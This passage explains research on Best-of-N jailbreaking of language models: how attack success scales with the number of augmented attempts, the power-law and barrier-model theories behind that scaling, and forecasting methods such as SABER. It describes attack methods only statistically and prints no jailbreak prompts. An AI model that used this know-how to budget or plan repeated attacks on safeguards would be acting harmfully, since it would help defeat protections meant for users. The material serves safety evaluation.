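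The researchers found slight patterns in which attempts succeeded. They trained standard classifiers to predict success from the augmentation settings and an encoding of the original recording, using 1,804 examples split evenly between successes and failures. The best classifier scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Successful audio settings also tended to cluster together, perhaps because the language models are weaker on unusual sounds. These patterns are too faint to identify a successful prompt in advance.

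The sensitivity to small changes is also a problem for a search that builds on earlier successes. If a slight edit to a working recording usually makes it worse, searching near a success may be no better than searching elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES to search the audio settings for one augmentation that would work on many requests, and saw no steady improvement. They describe this result as preliminary. It is also weak evidence about searches that change the meaning or framing of a prompt, where a useful idea may survive small edits.

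### Some requests are harder on every model

It is hard to predict which attempt will succeed, but much easier to predict which requests will need many attempts. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests for each model by the number of attempts before the first success, with requests that never succeeded tied for last. They compared the models' rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

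For text, the correlation between most pairs of models was 0.6 to 0.8. Repeat runs on GPT-4o-mini with different random seeds correlated at 0.78 and 0.86, so results from two different models were often correlated almost as strongly as repeat runs on one model. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the request itself. The correlations between text, images and speech were weaker but still moderate.

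The exception was Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, whose ranking correlated with the others at only 0.3 to 0.5. Hughes and colleagues think this suggests that circuit breaking protects a model in a different way from ordinary safety training, rather than making every request harder by a similar amount. A tester therefore can't assume that the requests that succeed most easily on other models will also succeed most easily on a model with circuit breaking.

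The number of attempts was much less consistent than the ranking. For a single request, it often varied by several orders of magnitude between runs and models. Part of this variation is chance. If a request has $p = 0.001$ on every attempt, one run in ten will succeed within about 105 attempts, and another one in ten will need more than 2,300. A single run therefore gives a poor estimate of how hard one request is, even when a full set of requests gives a fairly stable ranking.

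### When N attempts are one attempt repeated

If the prompt never changes and neither the target nor the defence involves any randomness, sending the request 100 times is the same as sending it once. The usual formulas can still compute ASR@100 from the 100 recorded responses, but the result doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success over 100 real attempts.

Zhang and colleagues found this fault in their own experiments. One of their attacks used a fixed template to rewrite each request as a code-completion task, so all 100 attempts at a request used the same prompt. They had also set the target to temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so responses could differ only because of how the server batched its work. The stored data looked normal because every response had come from the model. The success rate per attempt was still valid as a single-attempt rate, but ASR@100 was not a valid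 measure of search. An audit of 95 stored sets of results found the fault only where the attack used a fixed template. The researchers raised the target's temperature to 1 for every attack and reran all the experiments.

They recommend a simple check for any Best-of-N result. For each request, count how many different responses the target gave, take the median over all requests and divide it by the number of attempts:

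$$D = \frac{\text{median number of distinct responses per request}}{N}.$$

$D$ is near 1 when almost every attempt produced a different response, and near $1/N$ when the target kept returning the same one. After the repair, $D$ was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main experiments.

$D$ can also be low when the attack is working correctly, because many defences return the same canned refusal whenever they block a prompt. If an attacker sends 100 different prompts, and the defence blocks 95 with one fixed message while the other five receive different answers, there are six distinct responses and $D$ is 0.06, even though every attempt tested the defence. A model that always refuses in nearly the same words also lowers $D$. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a low value as a reason to investigate, since automatically rejecting such results would exclude the strongest defences. Counting distinct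 prompts as well helps to distinguish a faulty attack from repeated refusals. Their faulty attack had one distinct prompt per request, while ordinary Best-of-N had 100.

A high value doesn't prove that the search was useful either. Rounding effects can reword a refusal even at temperature 0, and two differently worded refusals count as distinct. The check can show that a search was mostly repetition, but not whether the variation improved the attacker's chances.

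## Why success rises with the number of attempts

The success rate of Best-of-N climbs quickly over the first attempts and then ever more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that one formula fits most of their curves, for text, images and speech alike:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}.$$

Here log is the natural logarithm, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that differ between models. The left-hand side is 0 when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls, reaching about 0.7 at 50% and 2.3 at 10%. This formula is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, it is a straight line, and $b$ sets how steeply the line falls.

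Hughes and colleagues found the constants by fitting a straight line to such a graph. They spaced the budgets evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the crowded points at large $N$ would not dominate the fit, and left out the first five. The slopes were similar for many models, while $a$ varied much more. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, fitted the same formula to the text results. Several of them had also worked on the original study. The last column below, calculated from their values of $b$, gives the share of $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$ that remains after a tenfold increase in the budget.

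| Target model | $a$ | $b$ | Left after ten times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.63 | 0.448 | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.44 | 0.312 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 3.64 | 0.395 | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.64 | 0.492 | 32% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.16 | 0.303 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.30 | 0.256 | 55% |

(The paper calls the first model "Claude 3.5 Opus", evidently a slip for Claude 3 Opus.)

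For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the success rate. The success rate at 100 attempts was 41%, so the expected rates are 64% at 1,000 attempts and 80% at 10,000. The measured rates were 63% and 78%.

When the success rate is high, $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$ almost equals the failure rate, $1-\text{ASR@}N$, which is the share of requests that the attack has not yet broken. With $b = 0.3$, the law then implies that an attacker must make about ten times as many attempts each time they want to halve the number of unbroken requests.

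This law also appears outside jailbreaking. Schaeffer and colleagues point to *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which language models made 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. The same formula fitted the share of problems solved, with $b$ rising from 0.19 for the smallest model in one family to 0.37 for the largest. So the explanation can't depend on anything specific to refusals or random typos.

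### The puzzle of the single request

The slowness of the curve is odd, because success on any one request should come fast. For independent attempts at one request, the chance that all $N$ fail is $(1-p)^N$. When that chance is small,

$$-\log\left(1-(1-p)^N\right) \approx (1-p)^N,$$

and the right-hand side falls exponentially: every further attempt removes the same fraction of what is left. At $p = 0.01$, the chance of total failure is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. A power law with $b = 0.3$ would only have halved it.

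To check that single tasks behave this way, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each of 128 mathematics problems and each of the 159 HarmBench requests separately. In both sets, the individual curves fell exponentially while the average followed a power law. The mathematics problems are the better test, because Hughes and colleagues' record for each HarmBench request ends at the first success and so can't establish the shape of its curve. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that calling the HarmBench attempts independent isn't quite accurate, because of this stopping rule and because the program sent attempts in batches of 60, but they expect this to have only a small effect on their argument.

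### How a mixture of requests slows the average

Their explanation is that requests differ in $p$. Suppose half of the requests in a benchmark have $p = 0.1$ and the other half have $p = 0.001$. The last column shows the result if every request instead had the average value, 0.0505.

| N | Broken, $p = 0.1$ | Broken, $p = 0.001$ | ASR@N | ASR@N if all had $p = 0.0505$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
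| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

Within each half, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts. By about the fiftieth attempt, the attack has broken nearly all the easy requests, so nearly every request that remains is a hard one. The average $p$ among the remaining requests has therefore dropped from 0.05 to 0.001, even though $p$ for each individual request hasn't changed.

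Two groups of requests can produce a slow curve only for a while. By 10,000 attempts, the attack has also broken nearly all of the hard half, and the failure rate has fallen from 18% to about 0.002%. To keep the curve slow, the benchmark would need some requests with $p$ around 0.0001, others around 0.00001, and so on without end. After $N$ attempts, the attack has broken most requests with $p$ well above $1/N$ and few with $p$ well below it, so the failure rate is roughly the share of requests with $p$ below $1/N$. For the failure rate to fall as $N^{-b}$, the share of requests with $p$ below some small value $\varepsilon$ must therefore shrink as $\varepsilon^b$.

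### Two distributions worked through

Let $f(p)$ be the density of requests, that is, how thickly they lie around each value of $p$. The failure rate for the whole benchmark is the average of $(1-p)^N$ over that density:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp.$$

The simplest case is a uniform distribution, in which all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 are equally common. Then $f(p) = 1$ and

$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,dp = \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

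A tenth of the requests remain unbroken after 9 attempts, and a hundredth after 99. The failure rate therefore follows a power law with exponent 1, even though each request's probability of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If $p$ ranges only from 0 to some limit $c$ below 1, the failure rate approaches $1/(cN)$, so the exponent is still 1.

The measured exponents lie between 0.26 and 0.49, so real benchmarks must hold more very hard requests than a uniform distribution does. The Beta distribution allows for this. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, and when $\alpha$ is below 1 it rises without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Multiplying by $(1-p)^N$ only raises the power of $(1-p)$, so the integral is another of the same family:

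$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}.$$

$B$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, and $\Gamma$, the gamma function, extends factorials to numbers between the integers. For large $N$ the last fraction approaches $N^{-\alpha}$, which gives

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

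The exponent is $\alpha$, which controls how strongly the values of $p$ concentrate near zero, while $\beta$ affects only the constant in front. Setting both to 1 gives the uniform case again. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 3$, the average $p$ is 9%, yet a third of the requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and a sixth after 1,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues fit the jailbreak data with a Kumaraswamy distribution, which is similar to the beta distribution. They cut it off at an upper limit because even the easiest requests often had a chance of success per attempt, $p$, of only 0.01 or 0.1.

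### The lowest values of p decide the exponent

Schaeffer and colleagues then proved that the particular distribution doesn't matter. Suppose that close to zero the density behaves like a power of $p$:

$$f(p) \approx C\,p^{\,b-1} \quad \text{as } p \to 0,$$

for some positive $C$ and $b$. Then, for large $N$,

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}.$$

The core of the proof is short. When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-Np}$. Substituting $u = Np$ gives

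$$\int_0^\infty C\,p^{\,b-1}e^{-Np}\,dp = C\,N^{-b}\int_0^\infty u^{b-1}e^{-u}\,du = C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}.$$

Requests with $p$ much larger than $1/N$ contribute almost nothing to the failure rate, so the rest of the distribution can have any shape.

A second theorem states the converse, under mild conditions. If the success rate follows a power law with exponent $b$ at large budgets, the density near zero must behave like $p^{\,b-1}$. One condition is that no sizeable group of requests has a $p$ of exactly zero, because the success rate would then level off below 100%.

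The second theorem shows how much the power law implies about requests that nobody has broken. With Schaeffer and colleagues' constants for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 22% of the requests would have a $p$ below one in 10,000, 11% below one in 100,000 and 5% below one in a million. An experiment with 10,000 attempts per request can't confirm the last two figures, because it can only show whether the results follow the power law up to 10,000 attempts.

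$b$ therefore describes the combination of a model, an attack and a list of requests. A tester who adds several dozen very hard requests to the list will measure a smaller $b$ on the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why benchmarks should have the kind of tail that produces a power law. The first is that designers deliberately vary the difficulty of their tasks to avoid lists that are far too easy or too hard. The second is that researchers are more likely to notice and report a clean power law than an untidy curve. If the second conjecture is right, the law may be less general than the published examples suggest.

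### Why Llama 3 8B departed from the law

On Llama 3 8B, $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$ fell faster than any power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the attack succeeded on every request to this model within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the decline.

Hughes and colleagues report a final success rate of 94% for the same model, which seems to contradict this. The difference probably arises because they counted a request as a failure if reviewers overturned the judge's verdict. If Schaeffer and colleagues used the verdicts from before the review, every request could count as broken in their data.

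Hughes and colleagues found a milder departure from the power law with GPT-4o, whose curve bent slightly below the straight line, meaning that success grew somewhat faster than the power law predicts. Forecasts from the straight line were also too low for the models with the highest final success rates. The theory predicts such a bend when very hard requests are rarer than a power law requires. Two groups of researchers have since proposed different accounts of when and why the bend appears.

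### An exponential term under strong attack strings

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied a different attack. They added an optimised string to each request and then sampled the target model many times. Some of the strings came from GCG and others from AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts. They call this prompt injection, although it is a jailbreak by NIST's classification. Writing $N$ for the number of responses sampled, they found two patterns:

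$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx C N^{-\nu} \qquad \text{(no string, or a weak one)}$$

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx C N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N} \qquad \text{(a strong string)}$$

The first is the same power law, with $\nu$ in place of $b$. In the second, the extra factor $e^{-\mu N}$ eventually makes the failure rate fall exponentially.

Their condition for the second pattern concerns the safest requests. Let $p_{\min}$ be the lowest per-attempt success probability that any request in the population approaches, and set $\mu = -\log(1-p_{\min})$. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, $p_{\min}$ is 0, $\mu$ is 0 and the exponential factor disappears. If even the safest request gives way now and then, $\mu$ is positive. Halder and colleagues also assume that requests thin out near this floor in a regular way, governed by $\nu$. More exactly, as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the share of requests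 whose chance of a safe response is within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible value approaches $c\,\varepsilon^\nu$. They then prove that

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \sim c\,\Gamma(\nu+1)\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}.$$

For $p_{\min} = 0$ and a positive $\nu$, this agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' result. The case of a positive floor isn't entirely new either, since Schaeffer and colleagues had worked it out for a uniform distribution that starts above zero. Their formula gives a sense of how much a floor matters:

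| Distribution of $p$ | Unbroken after 100 attempts | Unbroken after 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| Uniform from 0.01 to 0.1 | 4% | 0.00005% |

The two populations look similar at small budgets. They start to differ at around $1/p_{\min}$ attempts, here 100, which is when the attack starts to run out of unbroken requests, even among the hardest.

Halder and colleagues found that a strong attack string can create such a floor. For Llama 3.2 3B, they compared the spread of safe-response probabilities over AdvBench with and without a GCG string. The string changed the distribution at its safest end, which controls success at large budgets, and the model's curve bent far from a straight line. For a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve stayed roughly straight under attack. The exponential term therefore depends on how strong the attack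 is relative to the model's safety training. The abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports the same broad trends for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on AdvBench and HarmBench.

Halder and colleagues also built a simplified model of how a string could have this effect, based on spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered internal forces. A completion is a string of binary values, and each prompt sets random couplings between them. These couplings determine each completion's energy, and completions with lower energy are more probable. The probable completions form separate clusters, and the researchers label some of the heaviest clusters unsafe. An attack string acts like a magnetic field pointing towards the unsafe clusters. If the field is weak, some prompts remain almost perfectly safe and the power law still holds, but a strong field keeps some probability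 in an unsafe cluster for every prompt, which is the floor that the theorem requires. The model proves that a plausible mechanism can produce this condition, but the measured curves are better evidence of whether real language models work this way.

### A barrier model with a drifting exponent

Biroli argues that there was never a fixed exponent to begin with. The argument starts with $q$, the chance that one augmented prompt succeeds when sent once:

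$$q = \min\left(1,\; e^{-h-g/T}\right).$$

In this model, a harmful response has to get over two barriers. The first, $h$, depends on the request and is the same on every attempt. The second, $g$, depends on the augmentation, which the attacker redraws for each new version of the prompt. A higher temperature $T$ lowers only the second barrier. With $h = 2$ and $T = 1$, an augmentation with $g = 0.5$ succeeds 8% of the time, and one with $g = 3$ succeeds 0.7% of the time.

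Five numbers describe a given model under a given kind of augmentation. Two are the average and spread of $h$, which follows a normal distribution across requests. For any one request, $g$ follows an exponential distribution, with many low values and few high ones. Two more numbers set how the rate of that distribution varies from request to request. The fifth is the correlation between the two barriers.

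Biroli also separates two budgets that other studies merge. The attacker draws $N$ augmentations and samples $M$ completions of each, so that

$$\text{ASR@}(N,M) = \Big\langle 1-\big[\langle(1-q)^M\rangle_{\text{augmentations}}\big]^N\Big\rangle_{\text{requests}},$$

where the angle brackets denote averages. Reading from the inside, $(1-q)^M$ is the chance that all $M$ completions of one augmentation fail. Averaging over augmentations and raising the result to the power $N$ gives the chance that the whole attack on a request fails. When $M = 1$, as in ordinary Best-of-N, only the average of $q$ matters, and that average is the request's $p$. The differences between augmentations then drop out, and the shape of the curve again depends on how $p$ varies across requests.

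Here Biroli's model and the power law part ways. In the barrier model, $-\log p$ has a roughly normal distribution across requests, so $p$ itself is roughly log-normal. Near zero, a log-normal density falls faster than any power of $p$. By the second of Schaeffer and colleagues' theorems, there can then be no fixed exponent. The slope keeps growing, at large budgets approximately as

$$\nu_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{\log N-\mu_E}{\sigma_E^2},$$

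where $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the mean and standard deviation of $-\log p$. On a logarithmic graph the line bends steadily downwards instead of staying straight.

To test this, Biroli made 10,000 single-completion attempts on each of 400 AdvBench requests, with noise added inside the model. The table gives the slope of the failure rate for Qwen2.5 7B under each of two automated judges, Granite Guardian and HarmBench's classifier.

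| N | Slope, Granite Guardian | Slope, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The slope would rise somewhat even if the power law were exactly true, because the law applies to $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$, whereas the table shows the failure rate, which starts near 100% and can't fall steeply until many requests have succeeded. Under a true power law, though, the slope would level off at $b$. A power law fitted to the first 100 augmentations gives slopes of only 0.13 to 0.28 over this range. The measured slopes rose well above 0.28 and hadn't levelled off by 3,000 attempts.

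This is good evidence against a fixed exponent on that model, but weaker evidence about the frontier models that Hughes and colleagues attacked with typos. Biroli also tested character-level changes on Qwen2.5 3B, and the barrier model closely reproduced the success rates, but that run stopped at 100 augmentations per request, before a drift in the exponent would be easy to see. The slight bend in GPT-4o's curve is consistent with Biroli's result, while a power law fit the other frontier models' curves well. A power law may therefore be a good enough approximation over a few orders of magnitude without being the true form. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a different curve, an exponential that levels off, though it relates success to the attacker's computing resources rather than to the number of attempts.

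Two further tests support the barrier model's proposed mechanism. Biroli fitted the model at temperature 1 and predicted the results at four other temperatures, with errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a version in which temperature lowers both barriers. Biroli also trained a linear predictor on the language model's internal state after it had read an augmented prompt but before it wrote anything. On two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B, the predictor captured much of the difference in success between augmentations of the same request, so an attempt's outcome is partly settled by the time the language model finishes reading. The predictor did much worse on Gemma 2 9B, where the augmentations differed less in their chance of success.

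If two models differ in $\sigma_E$, their safety ranking can change with the number of attempts, and a comparison at one budget can't show this. Suppose the median request has $p = 0.01$ on both models, but the spread is narrow on the first ($\sigma_E = 0.5$) and wide on the second ($\sigma_E = 2$). After 10 attempts, the attack has broken about 11% of requests on the first model and 23% on the second, so the first looks safer. After 1,000 attempts, the figures are 99.8% and 89%, so the second looks safer. The order reverses because the wide spread gives the second model more easy requests and also more very hard ones.

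### Whether a finite list explains the exponential term

Biroli has a different explanation for the exponential collapse that Halder and colleagues reported. Any benchmark has a limited number of requests, say $R$, and its failure rate is an average of $R$ exponentials:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}(1-p_i)^N.$$

Once $N$ passes about $1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is now the $p$ of the hardest request on the list, the attack has probably broken all the others, and the sum shrinks to a single term, $(1-p_{\min})^N/R$, which is a pure exponential in $N$. This happens on every finite list whose requests can all succeed, whatever the wider population of requests looks like. The invented benchmark with two groups behaved this way between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts.

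In Biroli's data, the effect appeared at around 100 attempts on Qwen2.5 3B, with Granite Guardian as the judge, when the slope rose from about 2 to about 100. Biroli also recomputed the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests and found that larger subsets followed the predicted curve for more attempts before departing from it. If the departure were a true property of the population, it would not depend on the number of requests sampled.

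The choice of judge also affected the number of attempts at which the change came. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses makes every request appear to have a $p$ of at least 0.01, and this floor by itself produces an exponential collapse. A human check of Granite Guardian's verdicts on the 20 hardest requests found that almost all of its positives were false. With HarmBench's stricter classifier, the collapse lay beyond the 10,000 attempts that Biroli made.

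Biroli's result doesn't mathematically conflict with Halder and colleagues' theorem, which covers both cases. On a finite list, the share of requests at the floor is at least $1/R$ and doesn't shrink as $\varepsilon$ does, so $\nu$ is 0. Putting $\nu = 0$ and $c = 1/R$ into the theorem gives exactly Biroli's formula. The disagreement is over whether the floor Halder and colleagues measured applies to all harmful requests of that kind or only to the ones on the list.

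Biroli's explanation, that the list of requests is finite, could still account for why the power law held without an attack string and failed with one, even though a benchmark has the same number of requests in both conditions. A strong string raises $p$ on every request, including the hardest. If it raises the lowest $p$ on a list from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the collapse moves from 100,000 attempts, where it would go unnoticed, to 100, where it would be easy to see. The stronger model's resistance also fits this explanation, since a string that barely raises $p$ on the hardest requests leaves the collapse at too many attempts to observe. Errors by the judge could explain the contrast only if the string also made false positives more common.

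So Biroli's explanation could account for Halder and colleagues' results, but the experiments don't establish it. Biroli used no optimised strings and states that the barrier model does not describe attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN. The barrier model assumes that every augmentation is drawn independently from the same distribution, whereas an optimiser picks its string because it works. A string tuned to push the language model towards compliance might well leave no request perfectly safe, as Halder and colleagues propose. Applying the subset test to attacks with such strings could decide between the two accounts. If the collapse stayed at the same budget as the list grew, the floor would be real, and if it moved to larger budgets, the list would be the cause.

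The distinction matters only for requests outside the list, because both accounts give the same curve for the listed ones. If a strong string creates a real floor, an attacker with a budget several times larger than $1/p_{\min}$ can expect to succeed on almost any harmful request of the same kind. If the floor comes from the list, some requests outside it will be much harder, and a tester who has seen the attack succeed on every listed request can't assume that it would succeed on the rest at the same budget.

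## Predicting success at large budgets from small tests

A full test with 10,000 attempts per request is slow and expensive. For a list of 159 requests, it can take 1.59 million responses, each of which must be judged, and a developer would have to repeat it for every new model, safeguard and attack. With 100 attempts per request, the same list needs 15,900 responses. Evaluators therefore run the small test and try to predict the result of the large one.

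Researchers can find the success rate for any budget up to the number of attempts they made by counting the requests that the attack broke. Every method of predicting success at larger budgets depends on an assumption about the requests that the attack hasn't yet broken.

### The exact estimate within the recorded attempts

Suppose a tester makes $M$ attempts at a request, records all of them, and finds that $k$ succeeded. The estimated chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

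$$1-\frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $N$ recorded attempts in which every attempt failed. With 10 attempts, 2 successes and $N = 3$, 56 of the 120 possible selections contain only failures, so the estimate is $1 - 56/120$, or 53%. ASR@N is the average of these estimates over all requests.

A more obvious method is to use $k/M = 0.2$ as $p$ and calculate $1-(1-0.2)^3$, which gives 49%. Estimates made this way are too low on average, because underestimating $p$ raises the calculated chance of failure by more than overestimating $p$ by the same amount lowers it. The combinatorial formula is unbiased. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to test models that write code.

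The tester has to keep making attempts after the first success. If the record stops at a first success on attempt $T$, the formula gives $N/T$, which is overstated in the same way as Hughes and colleagues' figures for intermediate budgets.

The formula also stops working when $N$ exceeds $M$, and its estimates become noisier well before that. For a request with $p = 0.01$ and 100 recorded attempts, formulas in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) imply that the estimate has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point at $N = 1$ and 48 points at $N = 100$. Averaging over many requests removes much of this noise.

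### Extending a fitted curve

Hughes and colleagues predicted success beyond the recorded attempts by extending the straight line of their power law. They fitted a line to each of 100 reorderings of the first 1,000 attempts per request and averaged the extended lines. The forecasts for 10,000 text attempts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. For 7,200 attempts, the average error was 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for speech. The average error across all models and media was 4.6 points.

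The forecasts were accurate for models with low final success rates but consistently too low for models with high ones. Hughes and colleagues trace part of this error to the reordering, which treats a request that failed in all 1,000 attempts as if it could never succeed.

They tried to correct this by giving each surviving request a random $p$ between the lowest value estimated for any broken request and about 1/32 of that value. The error fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points for text attacks on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the corrected forecasts for image attacks were too high by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many of the surviving requests on those models were evidently much harder to break than the correction allowed for.

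Kazdan and colleagues object to line-fitting because ordinary regression assumes that the points are independent and equally precise, but here every point comes from the same attempts, and the precision changes with $N$. In their tests, extrapolated lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

They also point out that a small test may show the wrong slope. Suppose the failure rate is really

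$$1-\text{ASR@}N = 0.9N^{-1}+0.1N^{-0.2}.$$

The first term dominates at small budgets and the second at large ones. Between 1 and 10 attempts the failure rate drops from 100% to 15%. A line through those two points predicts that 0.4% of requests will remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 2.6%.

### How SABER works

Feng and colleagues fit the distribution of $p$ across requests instead of the success curve. They call their method SABER, for Scaling-Aware Best-of-N Estimation of Risk. It has three steps:

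1. Make $n$ attempts at each request and count the successes, $k_i$ for request $i$.
2. Find the Beta distribution of $p$ that makes those counts most probable.
3. Use its exponent, $\alpha$, to extrapolate from the success rate observed at $n$.

The second step has to allow for luck. A request with $p = 0.005$ has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, so treating $k_i/n$ as the true $p$ would usually put it at zero. SABER instead uses the beta-binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each count when $p$ itself comes from a Beta distribution:

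$$P(k_i) = \binom{n}{k_i}\frac{B(k_i+\alpha,\;n-k_i+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

A program multiplies these probabilities over all requests and searches for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the product largest.

For the third step, recall that under a Beta distribution the failure rate at large budgets is a constant times $N^{-\alpha}$. Dividing the failure rate at $N$ by the one at $n$ cancels the constant and leaves

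$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 attempts, and the fit gives $\alpha = 0.4$. For $N = 1{,}000$, $(100/1{,}000)^{0.4}$ is 0.398. Multiplying this by the 40% of requests still unbroken gives 16%, so the forecast is 84%. It would be 80% with $\alpha = 0.3$ and 87% with $\alpha = 0.5$. SABER calculates a confidence interval similarly, by putting both ends of the plausible range for $\alpha$ into the formula.

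Rearranging the formula gives the budget needed to reach a target success rate $\tau$:

$$N_\tau = n\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

In the same example, reaching 95% would take about 18,000 attempts per request. With a larger $\alpha$, success grows faster and the required budget is smaller. (The paper's explanation of this formula reverses this relationship.) In three tests with $n = 200$, Feng and colleagues predicted that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

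Feng and colleagues have released a Python package that makes both kinds of forecast.

### SABER's accuracy at 1,000 attempts

To test SABER, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, for twelve combinations of attack, target model and judge. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request at random, forecast ASR@1,000 from them, and repeated the draw five times. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve results in the main table.

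The baseline is weak because it puts $k_i/n$ into the formula for repeated attempts, which gives a request with no successes in the test a zero chance of success at any budget. The 12-point error therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of Hughes and colleagues' forecast. Feng and colleagues also fitted the success curve directly, as Hughes and colleagues did, and found SABER more accurate.

The average of 1.66 includes several combinations in which almost every request succeeded and there was little left to predict. Best-of-N's random typos were a harder case:

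| Target model and judge | Actual ASR@1,000 | Baseline forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, general model as judge | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general model as judge | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

SABER's average error over these four rows is 2.8 points, compared with 19.0 for the baseline. In the second row, SABER predicted that 17.5% of requests would remain unbroken, but the true figure was 11.4%.

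SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate but leave its cause open. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for someone assessing a safeguard, because they make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

The error in forecasting ASR@1,000 fell only slightly with a larger test, from 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request to 1.3 with 200. When the total was held at about 8,000 attempts, dividing them differently made little difference. The error was 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 attempts each and 2.15 for 159 requests with 50 each. A tester with a limited number of attempts can therefore spread them across every request on the list instead of concentrating them on a subset.

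A fitted $\alpha$ doesn't carry over from one test to another. For typos against Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.81 with one judge and 0.54 with the other. The Beta distribution was also only an approximation. In statistical checks, it showed no clear misfit in nine of the twelve combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. The problem cases tended to have unusually many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded.

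### Forecasts out to 10,000 attempts

Feng and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of ten, and Biroli by a factor of 100. Biroli fitted three models to results from 100 augmentations per request and compared their forecasts with the separate run of 10,000 attempts per request. The models were Biroli's barrier model, in which the exponent rises with the budget; SABER's Beta distribution; and a plain power law.

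The table shows the typical factor by which each forecast of the failure rate was wrong for budgets between 100 and 10,000, calculated from Biroli's average logarithmic errors. A factor of 1 means a perfect forecast. With a factor of 2, if the forecast failure rate is 4%, the actual rate could be 2% or 8%.

| Target model and judge | Barrier model | Beta distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
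| Qwen2.5 3B, Granite Guardian | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench classifier | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, both judges must agree | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Granite Guardian | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench classifier | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
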